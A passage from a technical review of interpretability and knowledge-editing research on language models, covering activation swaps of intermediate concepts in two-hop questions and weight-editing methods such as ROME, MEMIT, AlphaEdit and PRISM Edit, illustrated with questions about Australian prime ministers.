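The researchers then used 50 two-hop questions and chose each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate step. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top output. Swaps succeeded in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With so few questions, the gap between Haiku and the larger models could partly be due to chance.

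These rates are high for a fairly crude edit. A model that had merely been disrupted would rarely give the correct answer for a randomly chosen replacement. In all three models, J-lens vectors redirected the answer substantially more often than logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors.

The failures are harder to interpret. A shortcut may have preserved the original answer, the J-lens vector may have represented the concept poorly, or the edit may have been too weak. The edit succeeded on 70 percent of questions, but the model may also use an intermediate step on some or all of the other 30 percent.

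### Which part of the intermediate concept matters

The J-lens selects vectors for their effect on the output, so it might miss other vectors that represent the same step equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the swaps with their probes for unstated concepts, which they had built without the lens.

They split each probe into a sum of up to 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance. On 90 two-hop questions, they exchanged one concept for another along each part and counted how often the new answer came first:

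| What the researchers exchanged | Success rate |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space part of the probes | 61% |
| Remainder of the probes | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space amounts held at their normal values | 6% |

The small J-space part worked as well as the J-lens vectors. The remainder worked less than half as often, 28 percent of the time, even though it contained most of the variance. That rate is still substantial, and much higher than the 5 percent in the experiment where the model thought of a sport or another item and named it.

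The last row helps explain the 28 percent. When the researchers held the J-space amounts fixed, most of the swaps that had worked failed. As in the sport experiment, later layers had apparently written the new concept into J-space.

However, holding those amounts fixed not only keeps the new concept out of J-space but also keeps the old one active there. If the experimenter replaced China with France outside J-space, China would still be active inside it and would support the original answer. This may account for some of the fall from 28 to 6 percent. Setting both concepts' J-space amounts to zero would separate the two effects, though the model might then fail to answer at all.

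For the party question, an experimenter could build probes for Gillard and Abbott from questions about their careers, electorates and ministers. The result suggests that the exchange would work best in the part of each probe that lies in J-space, and that an edit elsewhere could change the party indirectly.

### One country swap under several questions

Exchanging Australia for Canada differs from these tests because the prompt names the country. Gurnee and colleagues also tried this with several questions about France, such as its capital, main language and continent. They made the same exchange of France for China in each, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

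The same edit produced a different answer to each question, which a vector that only made the model output one word could not do. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four items, which gives 12 ordered pairs of items per question and 192 trials in total.

The new answer came first in 76 trials, or 40 percent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53 percent. The results at normal strength varied enormously between categories:

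| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |

Swaps worked more often for months than for animals, where they rarely succeeded. In most failures, the model still gave the correct answer for the original item, and the new item's answer often appeared lower in the ranking. The edit had moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough.

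A swap was more likely to work if the activation initially pointed strongly towards the original item's J-lens vector. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity:

$$\text{loading} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

A weakly active source gives the swap little to exchange. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

The researchers swapped countries in the middle layers, and the answer usually changed. This is surprising if a model looks up everything about a country at the country's own token in fairly early layers, because the vector at "France" could already have contained "Paris" before the swap. Either later layers can often look up the new country's facts, or the China vector already contains them. The result also shows that one-step recall can depend on J-space.

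The results for France are encouraging for replacing Australia with Canada, another country swap, which should change the answer from Gillard to Harper. But the questions about France had fixed answers and needed no year, so a country swap could work for capitals and still fail for prime ministers.

The edit should leave answers about other countries unchanged. *JLence*, a small unreviewed replication on open models, tested this by applying the exchange of France for China to a question whose answer should have stayed "Berlin". The control held in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, where "Beijing" had a probability of only about 0.005. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008. In Gemma 2 9B, "Berlin" started at 0.58 and "Beijing" ended at 0.72, so the edit changed the answer about Germany at least as strongly as the answer about France.

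Overlap between the country vectors could cause this. If the activation for Germany contains much of the France vector, exchanging France for China will also make that activation more like China's. The replication describes the edit on Gemma as a change from "European country" to China. An experimenter who exchanges Australia for Canada should therefore apply the same edit to "The prime minister of New Zealand in 2011 was" and check that the model still answers "John Key".

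### Would the same swap work on a year?

Replacing 2011 with 2014 should change the answer from "Gillard" to "Abbott", or from "Labor" to "Liberal" when the question asks for the party. None of these experiments included that swap, and the failures with number words are a reason to doubt that it would work.

Those failures may have happened because the model processes small numbers without using J-space, or because the J-lens vectors for number words don't match how it represents numbers. Either explanation could also apply to years.

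For the prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping 4 or 17 in Sonnet 4.5 had essentially no effect. Swapping the final 7 raised the probability of the implied answer, but not enough to make it the top output. Swapping the computed values, 21 and 42, had much larger effects. J-space thus seems to contain computed numbers more reliably than numbers given in the prompt, such as "2011".

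However, a year may behave more like a month than like a number in a sum, and swapping months sometimes worked. If the model splits "2011" into several tokens, the experimenter would also need a whole-word vector for it.

A J-lens swap could fail even if the model uses the year to produce its answer. Niwa and colleagues changed answers by transferring information about the year, and Park and colleagues did so by strengthening a temporal head's signal. If a swap failed where such an edit worked, the problem would probably be the vector.

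If the swap did change the answer to the party question, a second run could test how the year affects the answer. The experimenter would exchange 2011 for 2014 again but hold the amounts of the Gillard and Abbott vectors at their normal values in later layers. If the answer then stayed "Labor", the year would have been acting through the prime minister. If it still changed to "Liberal", the model might be associating the year directly with a governing party.

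### Does the inserted vector already contain the answer?

The main objection to these experiments is that the vector for an intermediate step could include a little of the answer. Suppose the spider vector is a spider part $s$ plus 0.3 times the vector for "8", and the ant vector is an ant part $a$ plus 0.3 times the vector for "6". Exchanging one unit of spider for one unit of ant then changes the activation by

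$$v_{\text{ant}} - v_{\text{spider}} = (a - s) + 0.3\,(v_6 - v_8)$$

The last term could change the output from "8" to "6" by itself, without any later layer looking up how many legs an ant has.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing two swaps over different ranges of layers. One swapped the intermediate concepts, such as spider and ant, and the other swapped the answers, such as 8 and 6. If the concept swap worked only because it contained the answer, both should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent, so the model seems to use the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

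An outside reviewer of the paper considered a subtler version of the objection. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might reach "Paris" by adding a general French direction to a direction for capital cities, without first identifying France. The reviewer thought this unlikely because, in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept was much more effective than swapping the answer. If France and Paris were both just expressions of the same French direction, the two swaps should work about equally well there.

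But when the reviewer's team rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts the reviewer examined, so the objection may be right for those prompts. A median may not reveal such cases, and the Sonnet 4.5 comparison included only trials in which the swap had succeeded.

The country test is also inconclusive. A China vector could contain a mixture of "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". According to the additive account of recall, a question about a capital raises the scores of all capitals, so "Beijing" would score highest. In the same way, a question about the continent would produce "Asia".

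The arithmetic prompt is harder to explain in this way. Its normal steps are 21, 42 and 49. Replacing 42 with 63 raised the probability of 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133 (63 × 2 + 7). If the 63 vector worked by carrying an answer, it should have favoured the same number both times. The result depended on which step it replaced, so later layers must have applied the remaining operations to it. In the same prompt, replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7).

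A similar test is possible for Gillard and Abbott. Abbott's vector could easily contain some of "Liberal", since the two words appear together so often. The experimenter could instead ask for the main rival of the governing party in 2011, which is "Liberal". If Gillard's vector were then replaced with Abbott's, a model that worked through the question would identify the Liberals as the governing party and answer "Labor". If Abbott's vector merely carried "Liberal", the replacement would reinforce the original answer. On the simpler party question, both explanations predict the same output.

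### Why models sometimes fail to combine two facts

A swap can change a two-hop answer only if the model uses the intermediate step. Researchers have found that models often fail to use this step even when they can recall both facts separately.

An early study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), scored how strongly each layer represented the bridge entity while the model processed a description of it. To check the score, the researchers added a comma after the description and measured the probability that the model would continue with the entity's name. For Gillard, the text would be "the prime minister of Australia in 2011," and the name would begin with "Julia". In most middle and late layers, increasing the score raised this probability more often than chance. The score therefore tracked something related to recall, but the test shows only that the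 model could name the person, not that it could use that person to answer a second question.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) found that lower layers identify the bridge entity and upper layers use it to answer the rest of the question. The paper proposed this order as a reason for failures. If the model identifies Gillard too late, the layers that could have looked up her party may already have run, and a transformer cannot return to them within the same pass.

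They tested this with back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer $\ell$ into an earlier layer $\ell'$ and runs the model onward from there:

$$h_{\ell'} \leftarrow h_{\ell}, \qquad \ell' < \ell$$

Copying the later activation into an earlier layer often corrected answers that the model had got wrong. Evidently, the layers needed for the second fact could retrieve it if the bridge entity was available early enough. But the edit also sends the activation through some layers twice, and the later activation may contain more than Gillard, including a weak trace of "Labor". Inserting only the Gillard direction into the earlier layer would better test whether the model had failed because it identified her too late.

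*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) explains the same result without the delay. In its account, the model's early layers recall entities from the later parts of the question with some probability, and this recall helps the model select the final answer. The model can answer wrongly because this recall is too weak. Back-patching would help by strengthening it, for instance by making "Labor" more available at the last token. Writing out "Julia Gillard" before answering would also help, because her name would give later tokens more context for recalling her party.

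Training data seem to matter too. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so the models could not have seen the combined answer before. They failed to combine two invented facts learned separately, but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn to combine facts if they have a lot of training data. It used questions that chained several facts together, and probes suggested that the models looked up each bridge entity in turn through the layers. To test this, the researchers copied activations from a second question that differed in only one bridge entity. This isolates one step of the chain better than copying from an arbitrary question. The party question has a natural pair of this kind, because the prime minister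 differs between 2008 and 2011 but the party is Labor in both years.

A model can correctly answer a question that depends on two facts without combining them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues discuss the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer correctly because it associates her with the United States, without working out the year. They therefore removed questions whose starting point, such as Johansson, and answer might have appeared together in training.

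The Australian party question would almost certainly fail that filter, because countless texts mention Australia and Labor together. The Eiffel Tower question that *JLence* used has the same problem. It asks for the capital of the country where the tower stands, and the answer, Paris, is also the city where the tower stands. In Gemma 2 9B, "Paris" and "France" appeared near the top of the J-lens readout in the same layers, which is equally consistent with a shortcut and with two quick steps. An intervention on France would be more informative than either the correct answer or the readout.

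Recent models can answer some two-hop questions that are hard to solve by association. At the start of 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported results on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31 percent and 7 percent, better than the newer Opus 4.5.

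Opus 4.5 is also one of the models in which swapping the intermediate concept redirected the answer 70 percent of the time. The two results are compatible because the swap experiments used much easier questions. Sonnet 4.5, for example, answered nearly all of them correctly without any edit. The success rate may well be lower for questions that the model can barely answer. Naming the party of Australia's prime minister in 2011 should be easy, but naming the party of a little-known state premier might not be.

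## Changing the stored fact in the weights

An edit to an activation lasts for only one run. Without the vector that Park and colleagues added, Llama 2 would again name Putin as president of Russia in 2009. Editing the weights changes the model until someone reverses the edit, so every later prompt passes through the altered matrix, including prompts the experimenter never considered.

Researchers want to edit a model's weights mainly to correct or update facts without retraining it. They have also used these edits to test theories of how models store facts, because if a matrix stores a fact, rewriting that matrix should change what the model recalls.

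### Writing one new fact

Meng and colleagues designed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) for this purpose. It alters the second matrix $W$ of a single MLP block, treating it as a key-value memory with one key per subject. To replace Gillard with Abbott for 2011, an experimenter would take three steps:

1. Find the key. Put about 50 short random texts in front of "Australia", record the activity of the block's hidden units at that token, and average it to get $k_*$.
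2. Find the value. Search for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer the 2011 prompt with "Tony Abbott" when it replaces the block's output at "Australia". The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues "Australia is a", so that the country keeps its other attributes.
3. Write the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

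Here $C = KK^\top$ describes how the keys already in use vary. Nobody has a full list of those keys, so the researchers estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column times a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name.

Multiplying $\hat W$ by any key $k$ shows what the edit does to other subjects:

$$\hat W k = Wk + \rho(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \rho(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

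For the edited key, $\rho$ is 1 and the block returns exactly $v_*$. Every other key receives the same change scaled by its own $\rho$. Suppose a block stores only two keys, (2, 1) for Australia and (2, −1) for New Zealand, where the first entry means "country". Without $C^{-1}$, $\rho$ for New Zealand would be 3/5, so New Zealand would receive 60 percent of the change made for Australia. With $C^{-1}$, which discounts the direction the two keys share, $\rho$ is 0. A real block has far more keys than hidden units, so some of the change will usually reach other subjects.

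To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability. Their efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one, and the paraphrase score is the same share for reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the correct answer remains more probable than the new one. None of these scores requires the model to output the new answer. If an edit from "Julia" to "Tony" gave "Tony" a probability of 2 percent and "Julia" 1 percent, it would count as a success even if the model continued with "the".

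### Writing thousands of facts

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys for the new facts, and let the columns of $R$ be the changes needed in the block's outputs. The update to one matrix is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

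where $C_0$ again describes the existing keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect them. ROME forces the block to return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts some error in the new facts to limit damage to old ones.

MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it first finds the vector that the subject's last token should have at layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply one sixth of the required change, runs the model again, edits layer 4 to supply one fifth of what remains, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest.

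The table gives results for GPT-J on CounterFact. The single-edit row comes from the earlier ROME experiments.

| Edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| ROME, one fact | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| ROME, 10,000 facts in succession | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 facts at once | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME's performance had begun to get worse by 32 edits. After 10,000, its three scores were close to 50 percent, the score expected from ranking the two answers at random. MEMIT kept most of its edits, though its neighbourhood score fell by about ten points. It also worked on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters.

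The researchers excluded any batch that gave two answers for one subject and relation. The formula shows why. If two requests share a key $k$ but need different changes $r_1$ and $r_2$, the edited layer adds

$$\Delta k = \frac{q}{1+2q}\,(r_1 + r_2), \qquad q = k^\top C_0^{-1}k$$

which approaches the average of the two changes as $q$ grows. A batch that included Howard, Rudd, Gillard and Abbott under "prime minister of Australia" would break this rule unless the key depended on the year.

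### Would an edit for 2011 change 2008 as well?

When the year comes last in the prompt, the key at "Australia" cannot depend on it, so the altered matrix adds the same vector there for 2008, 2011 and 2014. Putting the year first helps less than it could, because ROME averages the key over random preceding texts. Later layers could still use the year to get different names from the new vector, but the search for $v_*$ only rewards "Tony Abbott" for 2011. So the edit would probably often replace Rudd in 2008 and Howard in 2005 with Abbott too.

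No known experiment tests this on Australian prime ministers, but Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, ran a close equivalent on GPT-J. They collected 8,820 sequences of dated facts, such as the successive presidents of the United States, and found the latest fact in each sequence that the model could recall. They then edited the model to add the next fact, with its dates in the prompt, and asked the model about both periods.

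After a ROME edit, the model answered correctly 99.99 percent of the time about the new period but only 2.41 percent of the time about the earlier one. With MEMIT, the figures were 99.66 and 2.22 percent. The researchers had selected facts that the model could recall, so the edits had destroyed nearly all of the older answers. The prediction requires the wrong answers to be the newly inserted name. The scores don't show how many were, but the paper gives an example in which an edit that made Biden president also erased Trump's presidency.

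Yin and colleagues then edited the old and new facts together and also trained the edit to produce their dates. Accuracy on the earlier period rose to 20 percent with ROME and 30 percent with MEMIT, but MEMIT's accuracy on the new period fell to 86 percent.

According to Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, methods of this kind face a geometric limit. In Llama 3 8B, they compared the vectors at the subject's last token under prompts with an older and a newer date. The cosine similarity was at least 0.97 in layers 4 to 8, the layers they edit. For keys $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$, an update can separate the two dates by at most

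$$\lVert \Delta W k_{\text{new}} - \Delta W k_{\text{old}} \rVert \le \lVert \Delta W \rVert\,\lVert k_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

They treat the last factor as roughly zero and conclude that one edit cannot supply different values for different dates.

The conclusion is too strong for prompts with the year first. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.97 differ by about a quarter of that length, which could be enough for a suitable update to distinguish them. The conclusion also fits poorly with the evidence from Niwa and colleagues that the subject's vector carries part of the year's effect. But when the year comes last, the two keys are equal and the limit is exact.

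Huang and colleagues' solution is to write a single value that works for both dates and leave the choice to later layers. They search for a change $\delta$ to the subject's vector that minimizes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{new}} + 2\mathcal L_{\text{old}} + 2\mathcal L_{\text{undated}} + \Omega(\delta)$$

The first three terms penalize wrong answers for the new date, the old date and a prompt with no date, which should get the new answer. The last term limits side effects. This method, PRISM Edit, was compared with MEMIT and AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025). AlphaEdit multiplies the update $\Delta$ by a projection $P$ that removes its effect on existing keys $K_0$, so that $(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$.

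The test used 1,000 real changes of office, employer, sports team and so on, edited in batches of 100. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer for both dates:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.9% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| MEMIT | 4.0% | 27.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 19.4% | 95.3% | 6.7% | 19.2% |
| PRISM Edit | 37.4% | 97.7% | 47.7% | 41.2% |

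AlphaEdit received the old and new facts as separate requests and kept both in GPT-J almost every time. Either its keys differed enough between dates, or the matrix returned a compromise between the two values that later layers could decode. Huang and colleagues attribute a similar result on another dataset partly to scores being close to the maximum, but a method that cannot separate dates should not score that high. AlphaEdit's much lower scores in the other models suggest that its success depends heavily on the model.

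These scores are also weak evidence that editing preserves knowledge. Before any edit, Llama 3 gave the older answer only 15.7 percent of the time, so most edits had to insert both answers. Only 12 of the 1,000 records concerned heads of government, and each fact had two dates. Covering Australia from 2007 to 2015 would require one vector at "Australia" to support Howard, Rudd, Gillard, Rudd again and Abbott.

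Another experiment supports the idea of a shared value more directly. The researchers inserted their vector at the subject's last token in layer 8 for 100 facts, then tested the model with the new date, the old date and no date. It answered all three correctly for 98 percent of the facts. With a vector optimized only for the new answer, the model nearly always answered incorrectly for the old date. An experimenter who wanted the model to answer Abbott for 2011 and Rudd for 2008 would therefore have to include both years in the search for $v_*$.

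Another approach avoids the shared key by storing the edits outside the model. *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024) describes a graph of facts with start and end dates, which a language model consults at each step of a question. The graph can hold both Gillard and Abbott without conflict, but a name taken from the graph does not come from the model's weights.

### Tracing a fact and choosing where to edit it

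Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit from averaged causal tracing results. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing an individual fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. For each fact, at each of several layers, they measured how much of the right answer's probability the tracing restored and how much a ROME edit raised the probability of a new answer.

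At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to layer 6 still changed them.

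Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME raised the new answer's probability by over 96 percent of the possible amount, on average, at every layer tested except the last, which leaves few differences between facts for tracing to predict. But the researchers found the same pattern with reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, where edits are less uniformly successful. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer when noise is added to the subject, as in causal tracing. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2 percent more of the variation.

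Editing one layer can change a fact that the layer never stored, probably because all layers add to a common residual stream, where one layer's edit can outweigh what several others contribute. If a ROME edit at layer 6 replaced "Gillard" with "Abbott", this would show that layer 6 can determine the name, but not that it stored "Gillard" before the edit.

The result undermines the inferences that the layer with the strongest tracing effect is the best one to edit and that a successful edit confirms where a fact was stored. It does not refute causal tracing as a measure of where activations carry information about a fact, and it is consistent with the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

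AlphaEdit and PRISM Edit had some success changing facts in Qwen3 4B by editing its MLP layers, even though Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen models rely heavily on early attention layers for facts. MEMIT, which also edits MLP layers, failed almost completely in the same model. The failure of one method is therefore weak evidence that MLP layers are the wrong place to intervene.

### Whether the consequences follow

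If Abbott had been prime minister in 2011, the Liberals would have been the governing party and Gillard would have held some other office. Researchers call such changes the ripple effects of an edit, and in 2023 Cohen and colleagues introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test them. Around the same time, Zhong and colleagues began testing edited models on multi-hop questions.

After a ROME edit, some related facts are more likely to change than others. The edit acts at "Australia" in fairly early layers, so later layers could in principle use the new name to work out the party. But the search for $v_*$ checks only that the model outputs "Tony Abbott". It may find a vector that makes those tokens more likely near the end of the network without activating a feature for Abbott earlier. The model would then still answer "Labor" when asked for the prime minister's party.

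The edit would probably not change the answer to "Which office did Julia Gillard hold in 2011?", because the model's lookups run in one direction, which may also explain the reversal curse. Meng and colleagues likewise note that it takes one edit to change the city a model associates with the Space Needle and another to change the landmark it associates with Seattle.

In another of their examples, the edit did change related statements. After they edited GPT-2 XL to place Pierre Curie's work in medicine instead of physics, it wrote that he collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Both statements fit the new profession but are false. The model had evidently learned more than to repeat the word "medicine", but the details it added were ones typical of doctors. An edited model might likewise invent an election that brought Abbott to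 power in 2010.

Yin and colleagues asked models edited with ROME who had held an office in the previous term, and the models answered correctly 1.56 percent of the time. This result is harder to interpret because the models had also lost the older name when the question gave its dates, so they had little from which to infer a predecessor. When the researchers edited the old and new facts together, accuracy rose to 16 percent for the previous term and 20 percent for explicit dates. The small difference suggests that most of the failures came from losing the older fact, and fewer came from errors about the order of events.

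### Results in ordinary question answering

Most of the high success rates come from tests that help the model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the usual tests with ordinary question answering. They took questions that Llama 2 7B had answered incorrectly, edited the correct answers into the model one at a time, and asked the questions again. Another language model judged the full response. The six methods succeeded 38.5 percent of the time on average, compared with about 96 percent on the usual tests.

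The largest cause was teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer. If an edited model began its answer with "Julia", the test would replace that with "Tony" before the model predicted the next token. The model would then easily produce "Abbott" and receive half marks. The usual tests also cut the response to the length of the correct answer, so "Tony Abbott was defeated by Julia Gillard, who governed in 2011" would count as fully correct.

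The methods included in the average had very different success rates. ROME succeeded on 58.5 percent of questions and MEMIT on 55.2 percent, while fine-tuning a small part of the model did best at 61.1 percent. GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores edits in a separate memory, succeeded on only 1.2 percent. Without GRACE and WISE, another memory-based method, the average would be 52 percent.

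Average success fell to about 10 percent after 1,000 edits made one after another. This is compatible with MEMIT's results for 10,000 facts, because MEMIT calculated all of those edits together from an undamaged model, and each edit only had to make the new answer more probable than the old one to count as a success.

AlphaEdit's projection is meant to limit this accumulating damage, and the 2026 comparison suggests that it helps. After 1,000 records, Llama 3 gave the right answer for the newer date 43.6 percent of the time with AlphaEdit, 11.9 percent with MEMIT and 0 percent with ROME. With PRISM Edit, it was right 59.2 percent of the time. On reworded questions, accuracy fell to 32.2 percent with AlphaEdit and 48.1 percent with PRISM Edit.

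Huang and colleagues made the models generate their answers without help, but counted a response as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. By this measure, GRACE got both dates right for 93.5 percent of facts in Llama 3, although Yang and colleagues had found it almost useless in the same model. Yang and colleagues observed that GRACE often produced the right answer and then continued with wrong information, which Huang and colleagues' measure would still count as correct. GRACE also depended on the exact wording of the question. Its accuracy for the newer date fell from 95.1 to 7.5 percent on rephrased questions, no better than the unedited model.

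To test the Australian edit, an experimenter would therefore need to ask the 2011 question in several phrasings and read each response in full. If the model names Abbott every time, the experimenter should then ask the same questions about 2008 and 2010. If it names Abbott for either of those years, the edit has changed more than the answer for 2011.
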